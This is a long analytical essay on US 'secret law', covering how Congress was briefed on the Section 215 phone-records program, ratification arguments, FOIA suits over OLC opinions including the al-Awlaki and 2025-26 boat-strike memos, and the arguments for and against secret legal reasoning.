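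The clause does not protect members from discipline by their colleagues. House members must take a secrecy oath before they see classified information, and the Ethics Committee can act against anyone who breaks it, according to *Is "Secret Law" Really Either?* (Donesa, 2014). A member who disclosed a secret opinion could lose a committee seat or even face expulsion. Agencies would also have a reason to tell that member's committee less in future.

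### The papers for the 2010 and 2011 votes

In September 2009, as Section 215 neared expiration, House Intelligence Committee chairman Silvestre Reyes asked for a document describing the bulk collection of phone records. The U.S. Department of Justice (2009) sent a five-page classified paper that December and agreed that all members of Congress should have access to it. The paper disclosed that the NSA was collecting records of "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies", including calls within the United States.

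The paper was much less informative about the law. The declassified text states that the FISA Court must find the records relevant to an investigation, but it does not explain how nearly everyone's records could be relevant. No judge had explained this in an opinion either.

It also gave a flattering account of the program's performance. It called the NSA's violations "technical compliance problems and human implementation errors" and stressed that nobody had found bad faith. The declassified text does not mention the daily violations of the main search rule, or that Judge Walton had lost confidence in the government nine months earlier. It described bulk collection as an important tool "in identifying terrorist plots against the homeland", a claim that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's later review did not support.

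Members could read the paper only in the committees' secure offices, during a limited period and with committee staff watching. They could not copy it or take their notes out of the room. Executive branch officials were available nearby at set times to answer questions. Cleared staff from the intelligence committees, the judiciary committees and the leadership could read it too, but most members could not bring their own staff or discuss the program with them afterward.

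The invitations also came late. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote to every senator on February 23, 2010, and Reyes notified House members on February 24. The Senate passed a one-year extension of Section 215 on February 24, and the House followed on February 25.

In February 2011 the U.S. Department of Justice (2011) sent both committees an updated paper and again asked them to share it with all members. The Senate committee did so. The House committee, now under Mike Rogers, did not. It invited all 435 House members to classified briefings instead. A spokeswoman told *The Washington Post* that the paper "did not fully explain the programs" and that members at the briefings could ask officials questions. Justin Amash, a Republican first elected in 2010, compared the briefings to "a game of 20 questions", because members who had never heard of the program did not know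 what to ask. Both comments appear in *House panel withheld document on NSA surveillance program from members* (2013), the *Post* story republished by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor.

A good briefing could have told members more than five pages did, but only if they attended. On May 18, 2011, 48 House members attended a briefing by FBI Director Robert Mueller and the bureau's general counsel, according to emptywheel's *After Lying in a Closed Surveillance Briefing in 2011*. Eight days later, the House voted 250 to 153 and the Senate 72 to 23 to renew Section 215 for four years.

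The administration prepared a similar paper for the next renewal of Section 702. The paper disclosed Judge Bates's 2011 ruling against the NSA to members, but Lawfare, a national security website, noted that it presented the episode as an example of the compliance system working well.

### Warnings without details

Wyden and Senator Mark Udall of Colorado, who both sat on the Intelligence Committee, tried to alert the public before the 2011 vote. On May 24, Wyden asked Udall how senators could have a thoughtful debate about a law whose interpretation was secret (Congressional Record, *PATRIOT Sunsets Extension Act of 2011*, 2011). The next day, they and two other senators proposed an amendment that would have required the Attorney General to publish the official interpretation (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Amendment Requires Government to End Practice of Secretly Interpreting Law*, 2011).

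On May 26 Wyden told the Senate that there were "two PATRIOT Acts in America", the published text and the government's secret interpretation of it. He also warned that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had interpreted the law. In the Congressional Record's *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law* (2011), he and Udall discussed the problem with Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair. Wyden and Udall dropped the amendment after she promised a hearing.

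Sen. Ron Wyden explained in a July 2013 speech, *Sen. Ron Wyden on NSA Spying*, that Senate rules had barred him from giving specifics. In his warnings, he could say that a secret interpretation of the law existed, but not what it allowed. Senators outside the Intelligence Committee could read the classified paper, while voters could only trust Wyden or the officials who disagreed with him.

In 2013 Wyden tried to get an official to acknowledge the collection in public. At an open hearing on March 12, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data of any kind about millions of Americans. Clapper replied "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly." The answer was false. Wyden had sent Clapper's office the question a day in advance, and his staff later gave Clapper a chance to correct the answer, but he did not. The committee's members had been briefed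 on the phone records program, but none publicly contradicted him.

After Edward Snowden's leak that June, Clapper told NBC that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. He then apologized to the committee in a letter and said he had not thought of Section 215. These explanations are hard to reconcile, since someone looking for the least untruthful answer must have known what the question was about. He could have declined to answer in open session.

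### Whether Congress approved the interpretation

Courts generally presume that Congress knows how judges and agencies have interpreted a statute, and that it adopts, or "ratifies", that interpretation if it re-enacts the statute without changing the words. The Supreme Court stated this rule in *Lorillard v. Pons* (1978). After the leak, the government used this rule to argue that Congress had ratified the bulk collection of phone records by renewing Section 215.

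Judge Claire Eagan accepted the argument in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's opinion of August 2013. She conceded that one might expect the presumption to fail when legal decisions are classified, but she thought every member of Congress had been given an opportunity to learn about the program before the 2011 vote. She considered it irrelevant how many had used it, because a court should look at what Congress did as a whole. She also noted that Congress could have debated the matter in a secret session, as the House had done in 2008. Judge William Pauley also accepted ratification when he ruled against the ACLU that December.

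Eagan was wrong about the House. She inferred from the Justice Department's letters that the committees would share the 2011 paper with all members, but *The Washington Post* had reported 12 days before her opinion that the House committee had not. No opposing lawyer was there to point this out. Benjamin Wittes and Jane Chong initially repeated her account on Lawfare, but returned to the subject in *Congress is Still Naked* (2013) after Marcy Wheeler, who writes emptywheel, objected.

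In the ACLU's appeal, the Second Circuit rejected the ratification argument. The judges held that re-enactment cannot override a statute's plain meaning, and they did not think the text of Section 215 could support the program. They also noted that the government had deliberately kept knowledge of the program to a minimum, even within Congress, and that before 2013 nobody had published a FISA Court opinion authorizing it.

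The judges agreed with Eagan that courts do not normally count how many legislators have read a ruling, but they gave a good reason for treating secret rulings differently. People who dislike a public ruling can complain to their representatives, so if legislators have never heard of it, probably few people objected. Nobody outside the government could object to the phone records ruling. The outcry in 2013 showed that Congress's earlier silence was not evidence of general agreement.

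David Kris, who led the Justice Department's National Security Division when it prepared both papers, thought the decision rested on a rule that Congress cannot ratify an interpretation the public does not know about. He suggested in *On the Second Circuit's Section 215 Decision* (2015) that the best defense of such a rule was that ratification changes what a statute means without changing its words. If Kris is right, briefing all 535 members would not have helped the government. But the judges also relied on how few members had understood the program, so the decision does not clearly establish that rule.

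### Donesa's defense of the process

A few months before the Second Circuit ruled, Donesa, who was the House Intelligence Committee's chief counsel from 2004 to 2013, published the most thorough defense of what Congress did. He argues that the phone records program did not rest on secret law, because the law was a public statute and what changed was its interpretation. Section 215 had been public since 2001, and Congress passed and renewed it without a classified annex or a secret session. Nobody wrote it to conceal the program, which ran for more than four years on the president's authority before the government relied on Section 215.

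He points out that this happens to many statutes. Presidents have cited the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force to justify operations from the Philippines to Somalia, the detention of Americans, and drone strikes. Legislators had specifically contemplated few of these uses. Members of Congress also argued bitterly over whether the Affordable Care Act required their staff to buy insurance through its exchanges. A statute remains valid even when members disagree about what they voted for, as they often do.

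Donesa's strongest argument is that representatives who had not seen the 2011 paper had agreed to let a few colleagues study such matters for them, because the House adopts its own rules at the start of each Congress. Members follow specialists on other complicated bills in much the same way. The Constitution lets each house set its procedures and keep parts of its proceedings secret. The House gave its intelligence committee the "exclusive" job of studying intelligence sources and methods, and used that word for no other committee's jurisdiction. It also barred the committee from sharing classified information with other members except through set procedures. Without such limits, he argues, the executive branch would have less reason to share secrets with Congress.

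Members also had public clues about the bulk collection of phone records. As Kris (2014) points out in *On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things*, news organizations had reported it, and opponents had challenged it in court, years before Snowden's leak. In 2011 a Justice Department official testified publicly that some Section 215 orders supported "important and highly sensitive intelligence collection operations". Representative James Sensenbrenner attended that hearing but later complained that he had been given the impression that the government used Section 215 sparingly.

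These arguments show that Congress validly renewed Section 215. But the critics were asking what the statute meant, and Donesa writes in a footnote that his question is "not really one of interpreting the meaning of text". The House can ask a committee to oversee a program for it, but it cannot let the committee make law, which takes a vote of both chambers and normally the president's signature. If House rules kept most representatives from learning how the FISA Court read Section 215, their votes to renew it are poor evidence that they agreed with that reading. The argument from the rules therefore weakens the argument that Congress ratified the court's reading.

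Every senator could have read a paper on the program before the votes in 2010 and 2011. Every House member could have done so in 2010, though at very short notice. Members who ignored the invitation have little ground for complaint. In 2011, House members outside the committees could learn about the program only from a briefing or from a colleague willing to talk. The public does not know how many people read either paper.

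Congress added the word "relevant" to Section 215 in March 2006. The judiciary committees handle most FISA legislation, but according to Donesa, the Justice Department did not offer them briefings on the FISA Court's orders until January 2007, ten months later.

His comparison with other statutes leaves out how people learned of the disputed interpretations. The administration published its rule on congressional staff and insurance, so opponents could attack it immediately. The wars and many of the drone strikes were also public knowledge. But the legal opinions on killing Americans with drones were kept secret, even from the committees that oversee the CIA.

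### The opinions on targeted killing

The law that requires the government to give the committees significant FISA Court opinions does not cover OLC opinions. Since 2010 a statute has required agencies to tell the intelligence committees the legal basis for their activities, but it does not expressly require them to hand over the opinion itself.

In July 2010 David Barron, then OLC's acting head, signed a memo concluding that the government could lawfully kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen. Officials considered him a leader of al-Qaeda's branch there, and a drone strike killed him in September 2011. Wyden and other members of the Senate Intelligence Committee spent about two years asking for OLC's opinions on killing Americans. In June 2012 the Justice Department instead gave the intelligence and judiciary committees an unsigned summary of the legal argument.

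NBC News published the summary in February 2013, three days before the Senate Intelligence Committee's hearing on John Brennan's nomination to run the CIA. President Obama then let the House and Senate intelligence committees see some of the opinions. In March, shortly before the Senate committee voted on Brennan, the White House agreed to show it the remaining opinions about Americans. Members of the Senate Judiciary Committee also got access to the al-Awlaki memo in 2013. The other senators didn't get access until May 2014, when they were about to vote on making Barron a federal appeals judge. Both times, the White House gave senators access when it needed their votes, well over a year after al-Awlaki's death.

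## Suing to challenge or uncover a secret opinion

Senators could bargain with their votes, but someone outside Congress who objects to a secret legal opinion has to go to court, either to challenge the program that relies on it or to demand the opinion under FOIA. Judges have dismissed most direct challenges without deciding whether the program was legal. FOIA suits succeed more often, but a plaintiff who wins usually gets a redacted document years after the program began, without a ruling on whether the opinion's reasoning is correct.

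### Why direct challenges usually fail

A federal court will hear a case only from someone with "standing", which means the disputed conduct has injured them or is about to. On the day Section 702 became law in 2008, a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organizations sued to strike it down. Their work required them to talk to people abroad whom the government was likely to be watching. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected the suit by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs were relying on a chain of guesses. For the law to harm them, the government would have to target their contacts, choose Section 702 over its other powers, get the FISA Court's approval, and succeed in intercepting messages that included the plaintiffs' own. Some plaintiffs had paid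 to travel abroad and talk in person, but Alito said people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they only fear.

Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought interception was very likely, given whom the plaintiffs talked to. They could not prove it because the government keeps its list of targets secret. About three months later, Edward Snowden leaked a phone records order from a different program. The order went to a Verizon subsidiary that served the ACLU, so the ACLU could show that the NSA was collecting its records. Without the leak, the Second Circuit would probably never have ruled on Section 215.

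A plaintiff with standing can still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit by the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash. The justices accepted the Air Force's claim of secrecy over the accident report without reading it. The report, which became public decades later, dealt largely with engine trouble and missed maintenance.

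Sometimes the state secrets privilege removes only a piece of evidence, and the plaintiff can continue without it. If the trial itself might expose secrets, the judge ends the case. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued over the NSA's scanning of traffic on internet cables. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Virginia, found that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to go forward, but dismissed the suit because the government could not defend itself without revealing how the surveillance worked.

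Courts have been just as reluctant to review targeted killing. In 2010 Anwar al-Awlaki's father sued to stop the government from killing his son. Judge John Bates, who also sat on the FISA Court, held that the father lacked standing. He also held that the Constitution left such decisions to the president and Congress, a conclusion he admitted was "somewhat unsettling".

Criminal defendants have a better claim to be heard, since a prosecution is plainly an injury. FISA requires the government to notify defendants if it plans to use evidence "obtained or derived from" its surveillance. During the *Clapper* case, Solicitor General Donald Verrilli assured the justices that defendants would get this notice and could then challenge Section 702, and Justice Alito relied on that assurance in his opinion. But prosecutors were not telling defendants when Section 702 had led to the evidence against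 them. Verrilli found out after the ruling and pressed the Justice Department to change its practice. The department sent the first such notice in October 2013, more than five years after Section 702 became law.

Investigators can also avoid the issue by finding the same evidence again through ordinary means. Reuters reported in August 2013 that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from intelligence intercepts and told agents to conceal their source. Agents called this "parallel construction". Basaaly Moalin learned that the NSA's phone records had played a part in his case only because an FBI official mentioned it to Congress months after Moalin's conviction. The Ninth Circuit later held that the Constitution requires notice when prosecutors use evidence from foreign intelligence surveillance of a defendant. It did not decide whether the government had been required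 to notify Moalin, because it thought notice would not have changed the outcome.

### Asking for the opinion itself

FOIA removes the problem of standing, since a refused request is enough to sue over. The agency then has to justify the refusal to a judge, who may read the document in private. Three of the statute's exemptions matter for secret law:

- **Exemption 1** covers properly classified information.
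- **Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects, such as intelligence sources and methods.
- **Exemption 5** covers internal documents that an agency could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit.

Judges rarely question a claim that information is classified, but they can order an agency to black out the classified parts and release the rest. Exemption 5 is often the bigger obstacle for someone seeking an OLC opinion, because it can cover legal reasoning that contains no classified facts. It includes the attorney-client privilege and the "deliberative process" privilege, which protects advice officials exchange before making a decision. The exemption should matter less in EPIC's suit over the March 2026 surveillance ruling, since a court's opinion is not an agency's internal advice.

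The Supreme Court limited Exemption 5 in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). The general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board decided which accusations of unfair labor practices to pursue and explained the decisions in memos to regional offices. Sears requested the memos. The Court ruled that the agency had to release memos explaining why it would not file a complaint, because those memos ended the matter and stated the rule the agency had applied. The agency could withhold memos that told a regional office to file a complaint, because they started a case that the board had yet to decide.

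The Court reasoned that officials need to speak freely while they are arguing about a decision. Once an agency acts on a set of reasons, those reasons become its "working law", and the public has a strong claim to see them. An agency also loses the protection for an internal memo if it expressly adopts the memo to explain its action.

These rules are harder to apply to OLC, because OLC writes the opinion and another agency acts on it.

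### Two appeals in 2014

EFF lost the first of two major cases that year. It sought a January 2010 opinion in which OLC told the FBI that it could obtain certain phone records that companies volunteered, even without legal process or an emergency. The public knew about the opinion because the Justice Department's inspector general had discussed it in a report on the bureau's improper requests for phone records. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let the government keep the whole opinion secret.

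The judges held that OLC had described what the FBI was allowed to do, but that only the FBI could decide whether to use the power. EFF had not shown that the bureau had adopted OLC's reasoning as its own. The inspector general's discussion did not count as adoption, because the inspector general could not set FBI policy.

This keeps the most consequential opinions secret. The FBI could choose not to use the power, but OLC had already decided what the law meant for the bureau, and nobody outside the government could check OLC's reasoning.

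The second case concerned David Barron's July 2010 memo on killing al-Awlaki. *The New York Times* and the ACLU each sued for its release. In January 2013 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the government, though she complained of the "Alice-in-Wonderland" nature of her decision. Officials could tell the public that the killing was lawful, but she saw no legal way to make them release their reasons.

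The Second Circuit reversed her decision in 2014, holding that the government had given up its right to keep the memo's legal analysis secret. By then the government had officially released the unsigned summary that NBC had published, and the judges found that it closely matched the memo's analysis. Attorney General Eric Holder and other senior officials had also publicly defended such killings as lawful. The court let the government remove the facts about al-Awlaki and the planned operation, and published the rest of the memo with its opinion on June 23, almost three years after the drone strike.

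The released text showed how Barron had dealt with a statute that makes it a crime for an American to kill another American abroad. He read into it an exception for officials acting with public authority, as when soldiers lawfully kill an enemy in war. He reasoned that the exception covered a strike on an al-Qaeda leader because Congress had authorized force against the group in 2001. He concluded that the Constitution allowed the killing if capture was not feasible and the target posed a continuing and imminent threat. Lawyers could now dispute each step, but they could not check whether al-Awlaki met the conditions, because the evidence was still secret.

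The win did not automatically extend to related opinions. In *Order*, McMahon (2014) directed the government to give her unredacted copies of the other OLC memos in the case so she could inspect them privately. The appeals court later let the government keep most of them secret.

EFF and the al-Awlaki plaintiffs got different results mainly because of what officials had said in public. The FBI had not relied on OLC's opinion to defend itself, while the Obama administration had spent two years defending its right to kill al-Awlaki. These results give a cautious government reason to say as little as possible. Watzel (2026), the OLC lawyer who supervises its responses to FOIA requests, used this point in *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* to argue for more protection. He warned that officials would stop explaining the legal basis for an action if doing so made the government lose its privileges.

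### The memo on the boat strikes

Watzel was giving evidence in *ACLU v. Department of Justice*, a suit over OLC's memo on lethal strikes against boats suspected of carrying drugs. The strikes are a military campaign, not an intelligence program, but the government's arguments could apply to almost any OLC opinion, including one on surveillance or interrogation.

According to *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer 2026), a ruling by the federal judge in Manhattan hearing the case, President Trump authorized the military on July 25, 2025 to use force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organizations. On August 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth authorized lethal strikes on suspected drug boats, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board. OLC issued its memo on September 5, three days after the first strike. By the end of September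 2026, the strikes had killed 234 people, according to the ACLU's press release *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (ACLU 2026).

The memo reportedly treats the strikes as lawful acts in an armed conflict with drug cartels. The Intercept (2025) reported that it has a list of the designated groups attached and that it declares the people who carry out the strikes immune from prosecution. If so, it gives them the kind of protection that Jack Goldsmith compared to an advance pardon. The administration let members of Congress and their staff read the memo in mid-November 2025. One senator called it "broad enough to authorize just about anything", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

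Watzel gave a sworn account of how OLC produced the memo. Lawyers in the White House Counsel's Office who advise the National Security Council asked for the advice, and one of OLC's deputies signed the memo. OLC had first given the advice several weeks earlier, at a meeting with senior lawyers from the White House and three other agencies. The memo recorded that advice, explained it in more detail and set out the facts OLC had received.

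The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights, another civil liberties group, requested the memo on October 15, 2025 and sued in December. In March 2026 OLC refused to release any of it, citing all three exemptions. *Judge rejects Trump admin excuses for withholding OLC memo* (Kalmbacher, 2026) reported that the two sides had since moved toward agreement on two of the exemptions, which in theory could have allowed a redacted release. The government claimed Exemptions 1 and 3 only for parts of the memo, but relied on Exemption 5 to withhold all of it.

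### The argument that advice is not a decision

The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) makes the government's main argument, that an OLC opinion remains advice even in final form. OLC can tell the president whether a military strike would be legal, but it has no authority to order one. The president must also weigh whether the strike is feasible, how it would affect foreign relations and whether something short of force would work. The brief relies heavily on the D.C. Circuit's decision against EFF.

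The government also had to address the memo's date, since advice given after a decision can't have helped anyone make it. The ACLU (2026) argued in its opening brief that the memo came after the decision and that the Pentagon had in any case adopted it as working law. The government replied that what mattered was the advice, which OLC had given before the president decided to use force.

That timing is not entirely clear. The July 25 directive came six weeks before the memo, and Watzel said only that the meeting took place "several weeks" before the memo. If the directive was the president's decision, the advice may have come after he had decided. The government has not confirmed what the directive contained.

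On April 30, 2026, Senator Tim Kaine asked General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, what could justify striking boats without evidence of drugs on board. Caine answered that commanders were "rigorously following that legal opinion and those legal boundaries". The Department of Justice's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Further Support of Government's Motion* (2026) called this remark ambiguous because Caine had not named OLC or the memo. It contrasted his answer with two cases in which the Second Circuit had found that an agency adopted an OLC opinion. In one, the Attorney General had cited the opinion to assure state and local officials that they could enforce federal immigration law. In the other, the US foreign aid agency had cited the opinion in a publication and in testimony to Congress.

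The government's best point was that clients do not give up confidentiality by following a lawyer's advice or admitting they did. Otherwise, careful officials would have a reason not to seek advice. The government also argued that officials would be less willing to answer senators' questions if an unplanned answer could waive a privilege. It made the same argument in July, after Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, answered questions about the memo at his confirmation hearing. The Department of Justice (2026) wrote to the judge that "even final legal advice is not such a decision."

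The comparison with a private client is limited because OLC's opinions bind the agencies that receive them, and this one reportedly promises immunity. A company's lawyer cannot make the company obey or protect its employees from prosecution. Watzel acknowledged that agencies "traditionally will adhere to" OLC's advice on what they may lawfully do. He also said that the memo contained advice on how to carry out the president's decision, which makes it seem more like a set of instructions than a survey of options.

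### The ruling of September 30, 2026

Engelmayer rejected most of the government's case in a 66-page decision. He thought the evidence strongly supported the claim that the Pentagon was running the strikes by the memo's rules. That made the memo working law, and neither the deliberative process privilege nor the attorney-client privilege protected it. According to *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (Klasfeld, 2026), Engelmayer thought other parts of the administration, including the White House, had presented the memo similarly.

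Engelmayer applied a more practical test than the government wanted. He looked at how the Pentagon had used the memo and did not treat OLC's inability to order a strike as decisive. If other judges follow him, agencies will find it harder to act on an OLC opinion and still call it mere advice. But he is a trial judge, so his decision does not bind other courts, and the D.C. Circuit's decision against EFF still binds federal trial judges in Washington.

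The government's one remaining privilege was the presidential communications privilege, which protects advice that the president's close advisers ask for or receive while helping the president make a decision. It is broader than the deliberative process privilege because it covers whole documents, including final ones and ones written after the decision. The government argued that this privilege applies even to working law, because the working-law rule depends on the distinction between advice given before a decision and reasons adopted after it, and the privilege covers both.

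Engelmayer agreed that the privilege protected the memo when OLC wrote it, but he held that the government can lose the privilege by sharing a document beyond the president's circle for a purpose other than advising the president. The government had argued that it could not lose the privilege by sharing a document within the executive branch, because officials who later faced a similar problem could then not consult the old advice without risking its confidentiality. It dismissed the plaintiffs' main precedent, a 2013 ruling that ordered the release of a presidential directive. That directive was unclassified and had circulated widely, so the government said it had never been confidential.

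The boat-strike memo has circulated much less. The Pentagon's general counsel, Earl Matthews, swore that only four copies existed in the executive branch, all on paper. The Pentagon kept one in a safe, and only a limited number of senior officials, military leaders and their lawyers had read it. Engelmayer faulted this statement for not establishing whether those readers were advising the president or learning the rules for their own operations. "The fact that a military commander has a 'need to know'" the limits of their authority did not make them a presidential adviser, he wrote in a passage quoted in ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026).

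He ordered the government to give him the memo to read in private and to submit a sworn list of everyone given access to any part of it since September 2025, with their titles and the dates and reasons for their access.

Under Engelmayer's approach, the government can protect a secret rule by keeping the text away from the people who have to follow it. He recognized that a commander could follow the memo's guidance without having seen it, if someone had passed on its conclusions. An opinion is more likely to keep the privilege if almost nobody can check it than if it is widely shared. The Stellar Wind opinions, which even the NSA's lawyers could not read, would have had a strong claim to the privilege under this test.

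The government's position would protect far more. At a hearing in June, its lawyers argued that executive privilege protected the memo, and Engelmayer asked, "Wouldn't that be true of any OLC memo?", according to Common Dreams. The privilege requires a connection to a presidential decision, so it would not cover an opinion that the FBI requested for its own use. But the White House could often create that connection by having its own lawyers ask for the advice. John Yoo's August 2002 memo on the torture statute, for example, was addressed to the White House counsel. If sharing such an opinion within the executive branch could never forfeit the privilege, agencies could follow the opinion for years without having to release it under FOIA.

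### The fight over the access list

On October 8 the government asked Engelmayer to withdraw the order for the list. It repeated that circulating the memo within the executive branch could not forfeit the privilege. It added that forcing it to identify the memo's readers to a judge, even in private, would violate the separation of powers. Engelmayer paused the order while he considered the request. He pointed out that the government seemed to think the list would go to the plaintiffs or the public, when it could give the list to him alone.

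He refused the request on October 27 and called both arguments "baseless". He wrote that he had offered the government "a straightforward path to victory" if its account of the memo's handling was true. It had already given him the memo itself and only had to show him that the memo had stayed within the president's circle.

On November 10 the government filed a second declaration from Watzel and another brief. Engelmayer issued an order about the declaration a week later, and the government responded on November 18. The ACLU's list of filings through that date includes no ruling on whether the public can see the memo.

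If Engelmayer decides the privilege still applies, the memo can remain entirely secret even though he has found the military treats it as law. If he decides the government has lost the privilege, the government can still redact properly classified facts and can appeal. The appeal over the al-Awlaki memo took almost a year and a half.

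## Whether legal reasoning needs to be secret

In the boat-strike case, the government's lawyers have relied on particular privileges. The Senate's 2008 hearing on secret law addressed the broader question of why legal reasoning should be secret at all. Two witnesses, both lawyers who had served President Bush, defended keeping it secret.

### The defenders' case

Lawyers often cannot analyze a secret operation without describing it. Berenson (2008), in *Testimony of Bradford A. Berenson*, gave the example of a president who approves a covert operation. Government lawyers must decide whether it is legal, and because their opinions "must discuss the activity itself", the lawyers typically classify the opinions at the same level as the operation. Berenson, a former White House lawyer, saw no better arrangement. Courts usually have no role in such operations, and Congress legislates too slowly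 to rule on each one.

Even an opinion without names and dates can reveal a method. A Justice Department spokesman warned that redacted FISA Court opinions might let "a sophisticated adversary" work out how the government gathers intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Move to Declassify FISA Court Rulings Yields No Results* (2012). Robert Litt, then ODNI's top lawyer, said in 2014 that officials also worry about a "mosaic", in which a harmless-looking detail becomes damaging when combined with others. Publishing some rules would also help people evade them. Manes, though a critic of secret law, acknowledges the concern that taxpayers could avoid an audit if they knew how the government picks its targets.

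Berenson denied that any of this was secret law in the usual sense. He said that secret rules that could get private citizens punished would be intolerable, but that no such rules exist. Classified opinions and orders, he argued, govern officials, who "have access to them and know what they require".

Elwood (2008), a deputy from OLC testifying for the Justice Department, argued that confidentiality lets lawyers give frank advice. Without it, he said, officials might not ask for legal advice "at precisely those critical times when it is most needed". The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), where it observed that people who expect their remarks to be published may temper their candor to protect their own interests. Berenson added that the framers wrote the Constitution behind closed doors, and that the public did not see James Madison's notes of the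 debates until 1840.

Defenders also say the public has consented through its representatives. Litt described the intelligence committees as "the people's primary authorized agents and representatives" and said agencies send them dozens of written notifications a month. Donesa similarly argued that the House had agreed to rely on its specialists.

In *Logically Private Laws* (2018), the Canadian philosopher MacIntosh defends laws that can work and survive only if few people know about them. Publishing such a law would help criminals get around it, and might lead a well-meaning but misguided public to demand its repeal. He argues that these laws can be legitimate in a democracy if voters have openly created institutions and authorized them to act in secret. Spying, for example, works only if the target doesn't know about it. Elected representatives could oversee the laws without telling voters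 about them.

MacIntosh would allow secret laws in two situations. In one, an arrangement is best for everyone, but some people would wreck it out of ignorance or weak will. In the other, two groups are in a conflict that no arrangement could settle to benefit both, and each has a right to defend itself. He concedes that corrupt officials could use secret laws to enrich their friends, and he relies on oversight, education and the election of people with good character to prevent this.

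### The critics' case

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that rules must satisfy eight principles to count as law, including that the government make the rules public. On this view, a system of secret law is illegitimate because it fails a moral requirement of law itself. But Manes notes that even Fuller accepted that governments may sometimes have to "bow to grim necessity". Manes therefore asks what harm secret law does and whether the reasons for it hold up, rather than ruling it out by definition.

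One harm of secret law is that people cannot show that officials broke a rule if they don't know the rule. The detailed rules for federal terrorist watch lists were secret until a leak in 2014. An FBI agent who misunderstood a form put a Stanford graduate student on the No-Fly List by mistake. The government fought her lawsuit for years, and the error emerged only at trial. Berenson said that secret law is addressed to officials, and the watch-list rules were, but they kept a private person off airplanes. He also claimed that officials can read the rules they must follow, but the NSA's own lawyers could not get the legal opinions on Stellar Wind.

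Secrecy also misdirects public debate. Before Congress renewed Section 215 in 2011, civil liberties groups lobbied mainly against the risk that the FBI would use it to obtain library records, and it became known as the "library records" provision. They missed the bulk collection of phone records that the government was secretly carrying out under the same section.

Congress's change of position on disclosure also weakens the argument that the committees can consent for the public. In December 2012 the Senate voted 54 to 37 against requiring the disclosure of significant FISA Court opinions. After the Snowden leaks, Congress passed a similar requirement with support from both parties. The difference was that voters now knew about the phone program. Senator Russ Feingold raised a more basic objection in 2008, saying that secret interpretations were increasingly "being kept secret from Congress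 as well", as reported by Aftergood (2008), a researcher on government secrecy.

Manes accepts that publishing some legal rules would expose a secret program, but thinks fewer rules would do so than officials suggest. General rules usually reveal much less than detailed instructions. Before 2013, for example, the NSA refused to publish its rules for handling Americans' messages, although they mostly described what it could do with messages it already had. Manes also thinks the argument about evasion would justify keeping too many rules secret. Criminals could exploit a police department's rules on the use of force, yet nearly every department in the country publishes them.

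Manes argues that to protect frank advice, the government can black out the options that officials rejected and still publish the rule they adopted. The Constitutional Convention supports this approach, because the delegates kept their debates secret but published the Constitution. In *My Speech at ODNI Legal Conference*, Goldsmith (2015) called the worry about candor exaggerated. When lawyers have to show their opinions to the intelligence committees, he said, the supposed chilling effect is really "care and prudence induced by oversight".

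Elwood's own figures suggest that agencies can tolerate some publication. From the start of 2005 to April 2008, 86 OLC opinions became public, while the office signed 71 unclassified ones. Agencies evidently kept asking for advice. But OLC normally gets the requesting agency's approval before it publishes an opinion, so the figures do not show what would happen if it published opinions without that approval.

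In reply to MacIntosh, Manes asks who would decide when insiders may override the public. He also doubts that the public is as rash as MacIntosh suggests. Congress authorized much of the warrantless surveillance after it came to light, though exposing the CIA's interrogation program did help end that program. MacIntosh also appeals to public authorization, but voters who support having a spy agency have accepted its secret operations without agreeing to let it secretly reinterpret a statute that limits its powers, such as FISA.

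### Whether secret reasoning is worse

Goldsmith told the intelligence agencies' lawyers that secrecy changes legal judgments. Lawyers and judges find it easier to approve a program if the public will not read their opinion, and they hear fewer counterarguments. The American Governance Institute's *Testimony On Transparency for DOJ's Office of Legal Counsel Opinions* (2025) similarly argues that secret OLC opinions have at times given administrations permission to act unlawfully instead of the best reading of the law.

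Some of the secret legal reasoning had clear gaps. Yoo, for example, failed to mention FISA's 15-day wartime provision. Outside lawyers also found gaps in the reasoning behind the phone records program soon after the program leaked. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five Supreme Court justices had suggested that collecting a lot of data about a person might raise constitutional problems even if collecting a little would not. According to Manes, the FISA Court had apparently never considered this.

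It is harder to establish whether secret opinions are wrong more often than public ones, because outsiders mostly see the secret opinions that somebody leaked or fought over. A sound and uncontroversial one may stay secret indefinitely. Public argument does not guarantee a better answer. The ACLU lost its public challenge to the phone records program before Judge William Pauley, but it was able to appeal and won.

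People may also remain unsure of the rules after the government publishes an opinion. Manes describes legal scholar Jonathan Hafetz's argument that the problem is often loose legal standards, which give officials a lot of discretion. In that case there may be no detailed rule to disclose. For example, the published memo on killing Anwar al-Awlaki requires an imminent threat, but that requirement doesn't settle which threats officials will count as imminent.

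Vagueness explains less in the case of Section 215. The vague word "relevant" gave the government room for its interpretation, but secrecy hid what the FISA Court had decided. Secrecy can also keep a standard vague, because people normally learn what a vague term means by seeing how courts apply it.

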